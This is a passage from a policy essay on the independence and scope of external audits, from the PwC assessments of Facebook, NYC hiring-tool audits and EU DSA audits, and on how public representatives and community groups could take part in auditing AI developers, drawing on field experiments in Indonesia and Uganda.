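In 2013, PwC found little evidence that Facebook checked how phone makers used the data it shared with them, and wrote that this made faulty privacy settings harder to detect. According to MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019), Facebook responded by replacing the control with one that only required manufacturers to agree to its data policy. PwC tested the new control and found no exceptions. The problem no longer appeared in the assessment, but Facebook may not have been monitoring manufacturers any more closely. A reader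 who compared the lists of controls could have noticed the change, but Engadget's *Facebook didn't check how phone makers handled the user data it shared* (2018) reports that the public didn't learn about the 2013 caveat until Facebook described it in a letter to a senator in October 2018.

PwC declined to comment when journalists asked, so its defence has to come mostly from its correspondence. In 2015 the FTC asked how far the assessment had covered Facebook's acquisitions. PwC replied that the order required a privacy programme for Facebook itself, so the assessment excluded separately run businesses, though it did test the controls they shared with Facebook. The letters from Facebook (2018) and PwC show that PwC addressed its answer to Facebook, which it called "our client", for forwarding to the FTC, and offered to speak to the agency directly.

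This defence is reasonable on scope. The FTC had written the order and received the reports, including the 2013 caveat, and could have demanded a stricter audit. MLex also explains that the profession's standards required an assessor to have only a "reasonable basis" for its conclusions, which in practice often meant written policies. David Vladeck, a former FTC official who had championed these orders, said the agency would probably write them differently now. But the defence doesn't explain why PwC was willing to call the controls effective after seeing so little.

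The FTC eventually took a similar view. Its chairman told a senator that the agency had "effectively removed" assessors "in this case and others" by declining to re-approve those who were not rigorous enough, according to Communications Daily's *FTC Removed Facebook's Pre-Cambridge Analytica Privacy Auditor* (2019).

### New York City's check on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and post a summary online. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

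The department reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported at least 17 potential problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The potential problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting of results.

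The Comptroller called the 17 cases potential violations, and some may have innocent explanations. If all 17 were real and included the one the city found, the city missed 94% of them, which is worse than Gujarat's 88%. If only four were real, including that one, the city still missed three, or 75%.

The number of companies that wrongly passed depends on how the problems were spread across companies. If each problem was at a different company, 16 of the 31 companies that passed had a problem, or about 52%. If eight companies accounted for all the problems and the city caught one of the eight, the number falls to 7 of 31, or about 23%.

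Employers neither chose the department nor paid it for a favourable review, so it had no obvious financial reason to be lenient. It missed the problems because its staff didn't use its enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office about potential violations. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, also infer that its review criteria left out some of what the law requires, a gap that independence can't make up for.

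The department could also have been falsely reassured by how few complaints it received. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. If three-quarters of real complaints also failed to reach the department, it would have received only two or three of every 10.

A review of posted audits also could not catch employers that had posted nothing. An employer needs an audit only if its tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the employer itself first decides whether the tool does so. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, warns policymakers to consider how much discretion they leave to the companies they regulate.

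The department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to investigate all the potential violations or to research why so few people complain. Limited resources are a fair explanation for checking few companies, but the department hasn't looked hard enough to know whether non-compliance is widespread.

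### Audits under the EU Digital Services Act

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission can separately investigate and fine them, so it should be possible to compare the auditors' conclusions with the Commission's.

Auditors approved most of what they examined. KPMG (2026), itself one of the auditors, calculated that the share of positive opinions rose from 72% in the first year to 79% in the second, while negative opinions fell from 11% to 6%. The rest were "positive with comments". KPMG describes this as steady improvement. The platforms may have improved, but more lenient auditing could produce the same figures.

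In its first big decision, on 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency obligations it had been investigating since 2023. The decision doesn't settle the question, because X's latest auditor had declined to judge anything under formal investigation and so hadn't found X compliant with those obligations.

Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, describes how this came about. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only auditor in the first year to give negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as risks to public health and elections. FTI found, for instance, that X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but couldn't produce it. X rejected FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the Commission might reach different conclusions, and then hired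 BDO.

BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong to the European Contact Group, an industry group that advises auditors not to give a conclusion in many cases where the Commission is already investigating. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits. In the first year, auditors withheld conclusions on the systemic-risk duties for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, all of which were under investigation.

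The auditors say the Commission may hold important evidence they haven't seen. BDO wrote that it couldn't design adequate tests because it lacked documents explaining the reasons and benchmarks behind the Commission's proceedings. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

Their argument has some merit, because the law is new and the Commission makes the final decision on what it requires. But FTI reached conclusions from X's own documents. An investigation also suggests that a fault was likely before the audit, which makes an outside opinion more useful. If the investigation put the chance of a breach at 70%, a clean finding from an auditor that misses 20% of faults would lower it to 32%, while an audit with no conclusion would leave it at 70%.

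This practice also prevents anyone from calculating a miss rate. Researchers would need obligations on which an auditor gave a conclusion and the Commission later made a decision, but the auditors have mostly given no conclusion on the obligations where a decision is most likely.

BDO's audit of X was broadly favourable, although only 51 of the 75 requirements (68%) received a positive conclusion, with or without comments. BDO gave no conclusion on 10 because of the investigations. For the other 14, X reported that nothing had happened during the period to trigger the duty, so BDO looked only at how X had designed its procedures. X, as the audited company, was also responsible for interpreting the requirements and developing benchmarks where the law had none.

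Several positive DSA audits may also have missed the same problems. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) lists EY as the auditor of five of the eight social media platforms in the first round. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) examined the reports on all 19 platforms and search engines and found significant problems in how auditors had verified transparency practices, with patterns that recurred across platforms. Agreement among these auditors is therefore weaker evidence than the number of reports suggests.

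### Why a harsh report does not prove independence

PwC itself eventually submitted a harsh assessment of Facebook in June 2019, covering the previous two years. PwC found that Facebook lacked an adequate process for handling privacy incidents and hadn't properly vetted new products. It couldn't finish the work, but wrote that it would have judged the privacy controls not effective enough, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*.

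The firm and the client were the same as in 2017, but since then Congress had questioned Facebook's chief executive and the FTC had begun investigating. Another clean report would very likely have embarrassed PwC, so even an auditor that cared only about its own interests would have become stricter. PwC may also have become more independent, or learnt from the scandal where to look. The harsh report fits all three explanations.

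A harsh finding is stronger evidence that an auditor is independent when the fault isn't already public. Suppose a reader thinks an auditor is equally likely to be independent or lenient. If the fault has been widely reported, an independent auditor might criticize it 95% of the time and a lenient one 90%, so reading the criticism should raise the reader's confidence that the auditor is independent from 50% to only 51%. If only the company and the auditor know about the fault, an independent auditor might report it 80% of the time and a lenient one 12%, and the same criticism should raise that confidence to 87%. METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey is closer to the second case.

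Grading rules can also make a report look harsh. Under the DSA, one negative conclusion is enough to make the overall opinion negative. In the second year, 19 of the 23 audited services received negative overall opinions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026), although only 6% of opinions on individual obligations were negative. X was one of the 19. BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of 10 obligations it hadn't judged, and wrote that the opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments". A reader who saw only "negative" might admire BDO for standing up to X, although BDO gave no negative conclusion on any obligation it judged.

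An auditor can also have selfish reasons to be harsh. It might sell the repairs it recommends, or pad a report with small criticisms to look tough while leaving out a large one. In the first DSA audits, most recommendations were vague requests for clearer policies and better documentation, which a platform could satisfy without changing what its users see.

### Questions to ask of a clean report

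A reader can put these questions to any clean report, starting with the ones that take least effort to answer.

1. What exactly did the auditor conclude? "The company complied" is a stronger claim than "we noticed nothing wrong", and both are stronger than "the company has a policy".
2. Who wrote the criteria, and did they change after an earlier criticism? Facebook's replacement control shows why it is worth comparing the current list with the previous one.
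3. Which models, subsidiaries, dates and risks did the audit leave out? For anything outside the scope, the reader should assume that the risk is as high as it was before.
4. On which requirements did the auditor give no conclusion? These shouldn't count as passes.
5. What did the auditor test for itself? A useful answer includes how many records or tests it checked, out of how many, and who picked them.
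6. What did the auditor ask for and not get?
7. How serious did a fault have to be before the auditor would report it?
8. What did the company fix, dispute or remove between the first draft and publication?
9. What would the auditor have lost by reporting a fault, and how likely was anyone to find out if it didn't?
10. Has anyone re-examined this auditor's earlier clean findings, and how many held up?
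11. If there is a second clean report, did its auditor collect separate evidence and use different methods?
12. What has the developer changed since the auditor left?

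## Ways to give the public a voice in an audit

Anyone can question a finished report, but by then the auditor has already decided what to examine and which faults to treat as minor. People whom a model could harm might have decided differently. An audit can involve them in five main ways, listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form | What it could change | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
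| Being consulted | Criteria and scope, if the people in charge take the advice | Evidence, severity, publication and follow-up |
| Supplying evidence or complaints | Evidence, and sometimes scope | Criteria, severity, publication and follow-up |
| Joining the audit team | Evidence and severity, and scope as far as the contract allows | Criteria, redactions and follow-up |
| Sitting on the body that governs or licenses auditors | Criteria, minimum scope, publication rules and the discipline of auditors | Evidence and severity in any one audit |
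| Starting an audit, or receiving its full report | Timing and scope for those who start it; publication and follow-up for those who receive it | Criteria, and the auditor's judgement of severity |

The order is only rough, because a former employee with a copy of a test log may change an audit more than a board member who is always outvoted.

### What each form can do

Consultation is the easiest form of public participation to arrange, but also the one auditors can most easily ignore. An auditor could ask a group of older jobseekers what worries them about a hiring model, then either add a test for age bias or leave the audit unchanged.

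*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 152 people who worked on AI audits or related subjects. Of the 46 auditors who answered a question about involving the people most at risk of harm, 19 (41%) said that involving them was critical to their work. Only two linked to documents showing that they had done it. Client confidentiality may explain part of the gap, since few auditors shared documents of any kind. But one interviewee, who had led internal audits at a social media company, remembered sessions with lots of sticky notes and perhaps a couple of product tweaks, and had never seen the results reach the model, the code or the data. The survey is several years old and didn't systematically include community-led auditors, who presumably involve affected people more often.

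Complaints can show an auditor a fault that nobody thought to test for. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic cropping of photos favoured white faces over Black ones. Twitter later confirmed the pattern, according to the California Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 813. The company then published the code and offered cash prizes to people who could demonstrate further bias.

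Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, suggest a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, so that regulators can send auditors where reports accumulate. They warn that some people complain less than others. Residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods, for example, are less likely to report bad street conditions to a city hotline. Many people also can't complain about an algorithm because they don't know one made the decision, such as job applicants who aren't told whether a manager or a model rejected them.

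Auditors might not use the complaints they receive. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 35% of auditors either didn't know about reporting systems for AI harm or didn't include them in their audits. Requiring auditors to list the complaints they received and explain what they did about each type would make complaints harder to ignore.

A place on the audit team gives affected people some influence over how the team rates the severity of its findings. If a chatbot wrongly tells one in 200 benefit claimants that they don't qualify, an engineer may call this 0.5% error rate minor. Someone who has lived on benefits knows that a missed payment can lead to eviction, and may insist that the report treat the error as serious. Raji and colleagues would go further and let public-interest groups, law firms and journalists qualify as auditors themselves. They worry that academic researchers,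 whom some laws favour, will choose questions for their novelty.

Community members on the team would still face the same obstacles as other auditors. The developer could redact their findings or do nothing about them. In the survey, 28 of 43 auditors (65%) said they lacked a commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time.

The power to start an audit matters most when nobody else wants one. Raji and colleagues found that complaints often trigger public inspections in other fields, where regulators lack the resources to inspect everyone. Outsiders seeking to audit AI have sometimes had to go to court. In a case against Facebook, the American Civil Liberties Union represented housing groups, a communications workers' union and individual jobseekers. As part of the settlement, it had to demand access to study discrimination in Facebook's advertising system.

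Groups that represent the public could also be given the right to read the full report. A trade union that could read the unredacted version might notice that the auditor had interviewed only managers. The Illinois law lets the developer redact even what the attorney general sees. Raji and colleagues propose a registry of all audit reports, with summaries available either to the public or to people the registry has vetted. A registry would also show which audits took place, so a developer couldn't conceal an unfavorable one.

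### Who counts as affected?

The people affected by a hiring model are fairly easy to identify. They are job applicants, especially those in groups the model might score lower. The customers who buy the model are a poor substitute for these applicants. Raji and colleagues give the example of policing software. Its makers naturally attend to the police forces that use it, but residents of the policed neighbourhoods may want something different.

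For catastrophic risks, public representatives would be most useful on the body that sets the audit criteria. They couldn't tell an auditor much about how to test for a pandemic caused with a model's help, because nobody has experienced one. But when a developer sets a threshold for dangerous capabilities, it also decides how much risk is acceptable in return for the model's benefits. Nearly everyone would bear that risk, and those who don't share the profits have at least as good a claim as the developer to make that decision. People affected by harms such as biased hiring, by contrast, have something to contribute at every stage of an audit.

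Organisers can choose public representatives by lottery, as courts do with juries. This suits risks that fall on everyone, because nobody has to decide who is most affected. It works badly for harms to a small group. If 5% of adults belong to the group that a model treats unfairly, a random panel of 12 has a 54% chance of including none of them. Organisers would have to identify that group first and reserve places for it.

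Representing people who live outside a developer's home state is harder. Most people exposed to a Californian developer's models live outside California, and a state body has little reason to give them a seat.

### How California's public seats disappeared

Two drafts of California's SB 813 would have created a state commission for AI auditing, with one seat reserved for civil society and one for workers, but the law that passed in September 2026 has no commission. The table compares the three versions, using the texts that CalMatters reproduces and the Assembly committee's analysis.

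| Question | January 2026 draft | June 2026 draft, with July amendments | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | A commission of eight | A commission of seven | A state agency |
| How many public seats? | Two | Two | None |
| Who fills them? | The governor | The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee, one each | Not applicable |
| What role does industry have? | Members could not work for an AI company | Two seats for AI businesses | Engineers from AI companies must join the working groups |
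| What expertise must public members have? | Qualifications in AI technology or policy | None stated | Not applicable |
| What are they paid? | $100 a day and expenses | Nothing stated | Not applicable |
| What confidential material may they see? | Everything that would-be verification organisations submit | Nothing stated | Not applicable |
| What could they change? | Which organisations the state recognises as verifiers | The standards for audits and the criteria for recognising verifiers | Not applicable |

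Under the January draft, the commission's public members would have voted on which organisations could become independent verification organisations (IVOs), the state-recognised auditors. Under the June draft, public members would have helped write the standards that auditors apply, which is probably the more useful power because it affects every later audit. Neither draft gave them a part in judging a particular developer.

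The California Chamber of Commerce objected to the June draft, arguing that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for healthcare, finance, transport and every other use of AI, and that established standards organisations draw on thousands of experts. The committee's analysis suggested giving the commission more staff, or having it set up working groups to draft each standard. The final law keeps the working groups but drops the commission.

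The Chamber was right about technical expertise, but the two public members' job would have been to ask whose risks the standards covered, not to supply that expertise. Specialist working groups can answer technical questions better than a commission can, but nobody in them is required to represent workers or consumers.

The final law doesn't prevent the agency from inviting such people. But it requires the agency to consult "any of" a list of groups, which, read literally, would let it choose only AI companies and standards bodies. The agency must report the working groups' findings to the legislature, where public-interest groups could at least complain if they were left out.

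### Choosing representatives and equipping them

Whoever appoints a representative can choose someone likely to agree with them. Encode, an advocacy group, asked that the legislature share the appointments so that no single branch of government would have too much influence over the commission. The bill's author agreed, so in the July version the Speaker and the Senate Rules Committee fill the two public seats. Letting outside organisations nominate candidates would have further reduced the politicians' control.

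It would also have raised the question of which organisations to include. The Senate's floor analysis lists the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and the Children's Advocacy Institute among the opponents of the January draft. Oakland Privacy and Children Now supported the June draft. One civil-society member could hardly have represented all four. A rotating seat would give more groups a turn, though each new member would need time to learn the job.

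The January draft required every member to be qualified to judge whether a verification organisation's plan would reduce risk to an acceptable level, which would have kept out most of the people AI systems harm. A lawyer at a consumer group might qualify, but a warehouse worker whose shifts are set by an algorithm probably wouldn't. It would be better to choose the worker for what she knows about the harm and pay for a technical adviser who answers only to her.

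Pay affects who can accept a seat. The January draft offered $100 a day, or $12.50 an hour for an eight-hour day. An advocacy group's employee would still get her salary while attending meetings, but someone paid by the shift could lose money. Paying a public member $500 a day for 40 days a year would cost $20,000, which is small compared with the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for even their most basic audit. The money should come from a source that neither the developer nor the auditor controls.

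A representative also needs to see enough evidence to disagree intelligently. The January draft gave every member the same right to see what applicants submitted, so the chair couldn't have withheld it from the public members. In return, members couldn't own shares in AI companies except through funds, or take a job with an IVO for a year after leaving. The June draft's section on the commission's members contained none of these rules. Public representatives need conflict-of-interest rules as much as auditors do, because a campaigner could also own shares in a rival developer or work for a charity that a rival funds.

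### Two votes out of seven

Suppose a seven-member board decides the scope of a developer's audit. Its two public members want to test whether the company's model marks down older job applicants. The other five come from accounting, engineering and business, and most of them consider the test a distraction from the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Under majority voting, the two public members need two allies to pass a test they both support. If each of the other five members independently has a 20% chance of supporting the test, it passes about 26% of the time. If the board had no public seats and all seven members had that same 20% chance, the test would pass only 3% of the time.

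But boards seldom decide so independently. If the five share an outlook and always vote together, they have a majority without the public members. The test then passes only when the five favor it, which is 20% of the time, and the two public votes never affect the result. California's June commission might have been less one-sided. Even if both business members had voted against them, the public members could have won with support from two of the other three, who were an academic, an accountant and the attorney general.

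An audit could give its public members the right to publish a dissent. If two public members wanted to test for age bias and lost the vote five to two, the auditor wouldn't run the test, and the audit would find nothing that the developer must fix. But next to this finding, readers would see a page from the two members explaining what they wanted to test and why the majority refused.

The dissent can stop readers from assuming that someone checked the model for bias, though it can't show whether the model is biased. In an earlier example, a clean finding left a 12% chance of a fault if the audit covered everything, and 29% if half of the likely faults were outside its scope. A reader who hadn't noticed the omission would rely on the 12% figure. The dissent would also give a journalist or regulator a specific question to pursue.

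A right to dissent can also change the vote. The majority may agree to a small test of age bias to avoid a published dissent about its refusal. This works only if public members use the right sparingly, because people will notice dissents from two decisions in 40 but will soon lose interest if there are 30.

Members sometimes object publicly without any formal right to do so. When New York City published its first report on automated decision systems in 2019, members of the city's task force criticised the recommendations as weak and said they didn't reflect a consensus. But a board that handles a developer's secrets will probably ask its members to sign confidentiality agreements, and a cautious member may then say nothing. With a written right to dissent, she would know what she can publish. Her dissent should have to leave out only the narrow kinds of secret that the auditor's report must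 leave out, and it should appear on the same day as the report.

The board could also reserve part of the audit budget for the public members, who are in the minority. If they could direct 5% of $1 million, they would have $50,000 to spend on a question of their choice, without having to persuade anyone that it mattered. For the age-bias test, this would be more useful than a dissent because it would produce a result.

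### Proposals for oversight boards

Two academic proposals would create a permanent body to oversee auditors. Raji and colleagues propose an audit oversight board, either inside a public agency or as a separate public-interest institution. It would vet auditors before they got access to a company's systems, set the expected scope of their work and discipline those who broke the rules. It could also make auditors rotate between clients and ban them from selling other services to the companies they audit. This board and the "auditor of auditors" proposed by Brundage and colleagues are both modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms.

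The paper's main text doesn't specify who would sit on the board. A board of seven retired accountants could fit the description just as well as one with worker and consumer members. The two boards might enforce the independence rules equally well but make very different decisions about audit scope.

In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) propose a board that would write and update standards for how auditors work. They want audits to cover a company's development process and safety culture as well as its finished models. They say the standards should reflect the views of the public as well as those of developers, auditors and governments, and they ask for "continuing engagement" instead of consultation alone.

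They argue for a permanent board partly because AI products change quickly. They point out that ChatGPT moved through several underlying models and gained new ways of interacting with users in less than a year, so a standard written at the start would have been inadequate by the end. Public consultation becomes outdated in the same way, because people who commented on a chatbot that only answered questions have not been asked about one that can make purchases or send emails for them.

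But continuing engagement favours whoever can afford to keep attending. A large developer can send an employee to every meeting for years, while a tenants' group may be able to attend only two. Unless the board pays for public participation, companies could gain most of the influence over a process that is formally open to everyone.

### Tokenism, capture, delay and leaks

Critics of public representation have a good deal of evidence of tokenism, where an organisation invites people to take part but gives them no influence. Access Now, an international digital-rights group, left the Partnership on AI in 2020, complaining that civil society's role was shrinking. An internal audit lead at a technology company told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that staff met civil-society groups and tried to pass on their feedback, but that the company had fired people who opposed contracts with America's immigration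 enforcement agency. The interviewee didn't expect the company to give up billions of dollars over objections from affected communities.

Tokenism can be worse than leaving the public out, because it lets the developer advertise the public's supposed participation. To prevent this, representatives need at least one power that doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill, such as the right to publish a dissent or control of a budget reserved for them. A developer that refuses both should not describe its meetings as public oversight.

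An advocacy group could also capture a public seat and use it to promote its own cause or raise money. A right to dissent would make this more tempting by giving the group a larger audience. Fixed terms and disclosure of funding would help, and the majority could publish its reply beside any dissent. Two public members out of seven can't impose their views on the rest. Industry members have interests of their own, and the June draft gave them as many seats as it gave the public.

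Delay is a more serious objection when an audit has to finish before a model's release. A two-week consultation would add about 15% to a three-month audit, and a developer under commercial pressure might cut the testing short to make up the time. Most of the consultation can happen outside the audit, though. A standing board could decide once a year which risks every audit must cover, so its public members would need to consider only the unusual features of each new model. People can submit complaints throughout the year without delaying an audit.

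Every extra person with access to secrets makes a leak somewhat more likely, and public members may have less practice at protecting them than professional auditors. But public members don't need to see everything. To argue about age bias, for example, they need test results and some account of how employers use the model, not its architecture or the details of a biological weapons test. A technical adviser with fuller access could tell them whether the withheld material affected their question. Anthropic accepted a larger risk when it let METR's staff work inside the company.

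## Whether public representation changes what audits find

No published study appears to test whether public representatives change the findings of safety audits of AI developers. Such a study would need two sets of audits that differed only in whether affected people took part, and the published reviews include no such pair. The nearest evidence comes from field experiments on village roads and clinics, and from a few small projects on AI systems that governments and companies use.

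Public members could lead an auditor to notice different problems, rate the same problems as more or less serious, or publish more. They could also get more problems fixed. The evidence for these four effects differs a lot.

| Possible effect | Available evidence | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor notices different problems | Three audits in which community groups supplied people, data or questions; one online study | Suggestive, but nobody ran a comparison audit |
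| The auditor rates severity differently | The same online study | Weak |
| The public learns more | Nothing that isolates the effect of public members | Absent |
| More gets repaired | Large randomised experiments outside AI | Good, with mixed results |

### Government auditors and villagers in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) reports the most useful experiment, which tested whether government auditors or ordinary villagers were better at preventing the loss of public money. It took place in Java in 2003 and 2004, in 608 villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. Each village typically had a government grant of about $8,800, some of which usually went missing.

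He told randomly selected villages that the government's audit agency would definitely audit their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. The auditors went through the accounts, inspected the road and read out their findings at an open village meeting.

Separately, he tried to get more villagers to the meetings where project officials explained how they had spent the money. Some villages received hundreds of invitations. Others received both invitations and anonymous comment forms. Villagers put the completed forms in sealed boxes, and someone read out a summary of the comments at the meeting.

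As in Gujarat, the researchers took their own measurements. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing.

Making an audit certain cut missing spending by about eight percentage points. The invitations and comment forms cut it by 1.5 to three points, too little to distinguish from chance. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, and the number of attendees from outside the village elite rose from 16 to 29, so low turnout doesn't explain the result.

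Attendees discussed corruption somewhat more often at these meetings, but they took a serious step, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back, at only 3% of all meetings. The comment forms raised that share by 1.5 percentage points. Olken calculates that even if every extra step had ended corruption in its village, average missing spending would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

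### When villagers made a difference

The invitations to villagers cut missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials, which were a much larger part of the budget. Officials typically stole wages by persuading people to work as volunteers and then billing the project for their pay. A worker who discovered this had good reason to complain, since he might get the money. If the road had too little gravel, everyone in the village lost a little, and each person could leave it to others to complain.

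The reduction in missing wages was smaller in villages that hired more workers from elsewhere, who couldn't attend the meetings. That fits the explanation, although Olken treats it as speculative because he didn't control where workers came from.

The comment forms reduced missing spending only when village officials had no control over who received them. In a randomly chosen half of the villages, schools sent the forms home with pupils, and missing spending fell by roughly five to nine percentage points. In the others, neighbourhood heads linked to the village government handed out the forms, which had no effect. The heads apparently favoured people who liked the project, since the forms they handed out came back with higher ratings even though more money was missing in those villages.

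The figures for the schools are less certain than those for audits, and some versions of the calculation are not statistically significant by the usual standard, but this is still unusually direct evidence on how to choose participants. A developer that picks the users it consults is in much the same position as the neighbourhood heads. It may exclude critics without meaning to, because the users it knows best are probably the satisfied ones.

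### Does participation add anything to an audit?

AI developers will be audited whether or not the public takes part, so whether participation improves an audit matters more than whether it could replace one. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed the Indonesian data to see whether participation improved audits. Some villages had been randomly assigned both an audit and the invitations, so the researchers could compare villages that got both, only one, or neither. The table shows average missing spending. Its participation figures cover only villages where schools distributed the invitations and forms.

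| | Usual 4% chance of an audit | Certain audit |
|---|---|---|
| No extra participation | 30.3% | 19.2% |
| Invitations, with or without comment forms | 21.2% | 20.1% |

Participation alone worked nearly as well as an audit alone, and Gonzalez and colleagues estimate that it was almost three times as cost-effective. But adding participation to an audit had no measurable additional effect.

Villagers also seem to have left it to the auditors to confront corruption. In villages where an audit was not certain, people were 27% more likely to bring up corruption at meetings, and serious action was more than twice as likely. Challenging a village head in public is unpleasant and possibly risky, so people may not bother if they expect a competent official to do it for them.

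This reanalysis is a working paper, and it divides the villages into smaller groups than the original experiment was designed to compare. It also can't show whether participation would have compensated for a weak audit, because every audited village received the same thorough audit. Public members might have more to contribute to an AI audit that relies on managers' statements.

The villagers also had no influence over the audit. They watched the same spending as the auditors, so they may have duplicated the auditors' work. Public members with a say over the audit's scope could ask for a test that the auditor hadn't planned.

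The Indonesian audits show why this could help. Once village officials knew that auditors were coming, their relatives became eight percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and the project head's relatives 14 points more likely. The auditors checked the accounts and the construction but not who had been hired. Olken suspects that officials turned to favouritism when theft became riskier, although they may have hired relatives they trusted to work well.

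Any villager could have told the auditors who was related to whom, but it is less clear that involving villagers would have stopped the hiring of relatives. Gonzalez and colleagues found no increase in such hiring in villages that had participation but no audit, whereas Olken found that comment forms were followed by more jobs for the project head's family.

### Two trials in Ugandan clinics

Much of the enthusiasm for public monitoring comes from an earlier success in Uganda, which Bjorkman and Svensson (2009) reported in *Power to the People*. Local organisations ran two rounds of village meetings, where they encouraged residents to hold their clinic to account. A year later, residents were monitoring the clinics more closely and health workers seemed to be making more effort. More people used the clinics, fewer children died, and children weighed more.

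A larger trial followed this design as closely as possible and got a very different result. Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026), in *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, studied 187 Ugandan health centres and randomly selected some to take part in the programme. Residents and staff received report cards on their centre, with comparisons to the district average. About 100 residents attended a typical meeting and drew up a plan. Staff drew up their own, and the two sides then agreed on what each would do. The organisers returned every six months to check progress.

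The researchers interviewed 7,288 households before the programme and again about 20 months after it began. They found no effect on how closely residents monitored the centres, how often people used them or how many children died. The quality of care improved slightly, by 0.07 standard deviations. For example, centres were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important medicines, and patients were 2.3 percentage points more likely to say that staff had explained their diagnosis clearly.

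Since residents weren't applying more pressure, Raffler and colleagues think the staff improved because they had taken part in the programme. Care improved nearly twice as much where local government officials, who unlike residents could discipline health workers, had attended the meetings. But the officials' attendance wasn't randomised, so they may have chosen centres that were going to improve anyway.

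Raffler and colleagues attribute the difference between the two trials mainly to starting conditions. Health in Uganda was much worse during Bjorkman and Svensson's trial, about ten years earlier, and there was more room for easy improvements. In the later trial, child deaths did fall in the areas that had started with the highest death rates. Similar trials in other countries also tended to find larger effects where health was worse.

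This explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it by comparing subgroups and studies after the fact. The earlier trial may also have overstated the benefit, because a small study usually produces a striking result only when the effect is large or chance inflates it.

If starting conditions do matter, public pressure may achieve most at developers that nobody else is checking, and little at a company that already has competent auditors and fixes the obvious faults. The Indonesian reanalysis is consistent with this.

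The Ugandan residents also had trouble judging who was to blame. A clinic might lack medicines because its staff were lazy or because the government had failed to deliver supplies, and the staff could always blame the government. Public members of an AI audit would face a similar problem if a developer told them a test was technically impossible and they had no technical adviser of their own.

Patients in the later trial became more satisfied with their care even though their health hadn't improved, perhaps because staff treated them slightly better. Raffler and colleagues also mention research in which people became happier with a decision simply because they had been consulted about it. A developer might therefore truthfully report that public members were pleased with an audit that had found nothing new.

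### Which problems people bring to an auditor

The Indonesian and Ugandan experiments measured stolen money and the quality of care, so they show little about what public members would add to an auditor's findings. The Eticas Foundation's audits are more relevant because community groups helped plan them and collect the evidence. *Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, describes three cases.

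The first system, RisCanvi, estimates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. The auditors had almost no public data on it. Iridia, a group that defends prisoners' rights, helped them work out whom to interview and persuaded those people to talk. The auditors learned from the interviews that prisoners, whose lives the scores affected, were the least aware that the system existed. Prison staff supplied information to it but didn't know how it worked and didn't feel able to contradict its estimates.

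Staff were afraid to overrule the system's predictions, which is an important fault if the prison service relies on them to catch the system's mistakes. Eticas also tested the predictions statistically, but even a perfect test of that kind wouldn't have revealed the staff's fear.

In the second audit, Eticas examined how the insurer Zurich's face-scanning tool treated people with Down syndrome. The tool estimates a customer's age, weight relative to height and smoking habits from a webcam image, and uses these estimates to price life insurance. Cedown Jerez, a group that had worked with people with Down syndrome for years, recruited volunteers willing to share their data.

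The third audit examined whether ride-hailing apps offer worse prices or service in Roma neighbourhoods in Spain. Official records often omit these neighbourhoods, so the auditors needed a map from the Fundación Secretariado Gitano, a Roma organisation. The audit was unfinished in January 2025.

All three groups had spent years earning people's trust, so they were able to give the auditors something the auditors would have struggled to get on their own. A developer that recruited three strangers to a panel a month before an audit shouldn't expect the same help.

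Eticas Foundation's *Community-led AI Audits* claims that traditional audits miss critical lived experiences. They probably do miss some, but three cases that Eticas picked can't show how many. Eticas also wrote the accounts of these cases and promotes the method they describe, and no second team audited the same systems without a community group. None of the cases concerned a developer's safety practices.

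Even a modestly wider scope could be valuable. In the earlier example of an audit that left out half of all likely faults, there was a 29% chance of a fault after a clean finding. If public members persuaded the auditor to check for half of the omitted faults, that chance would fall to 21%.

### What untrained auditors overlook

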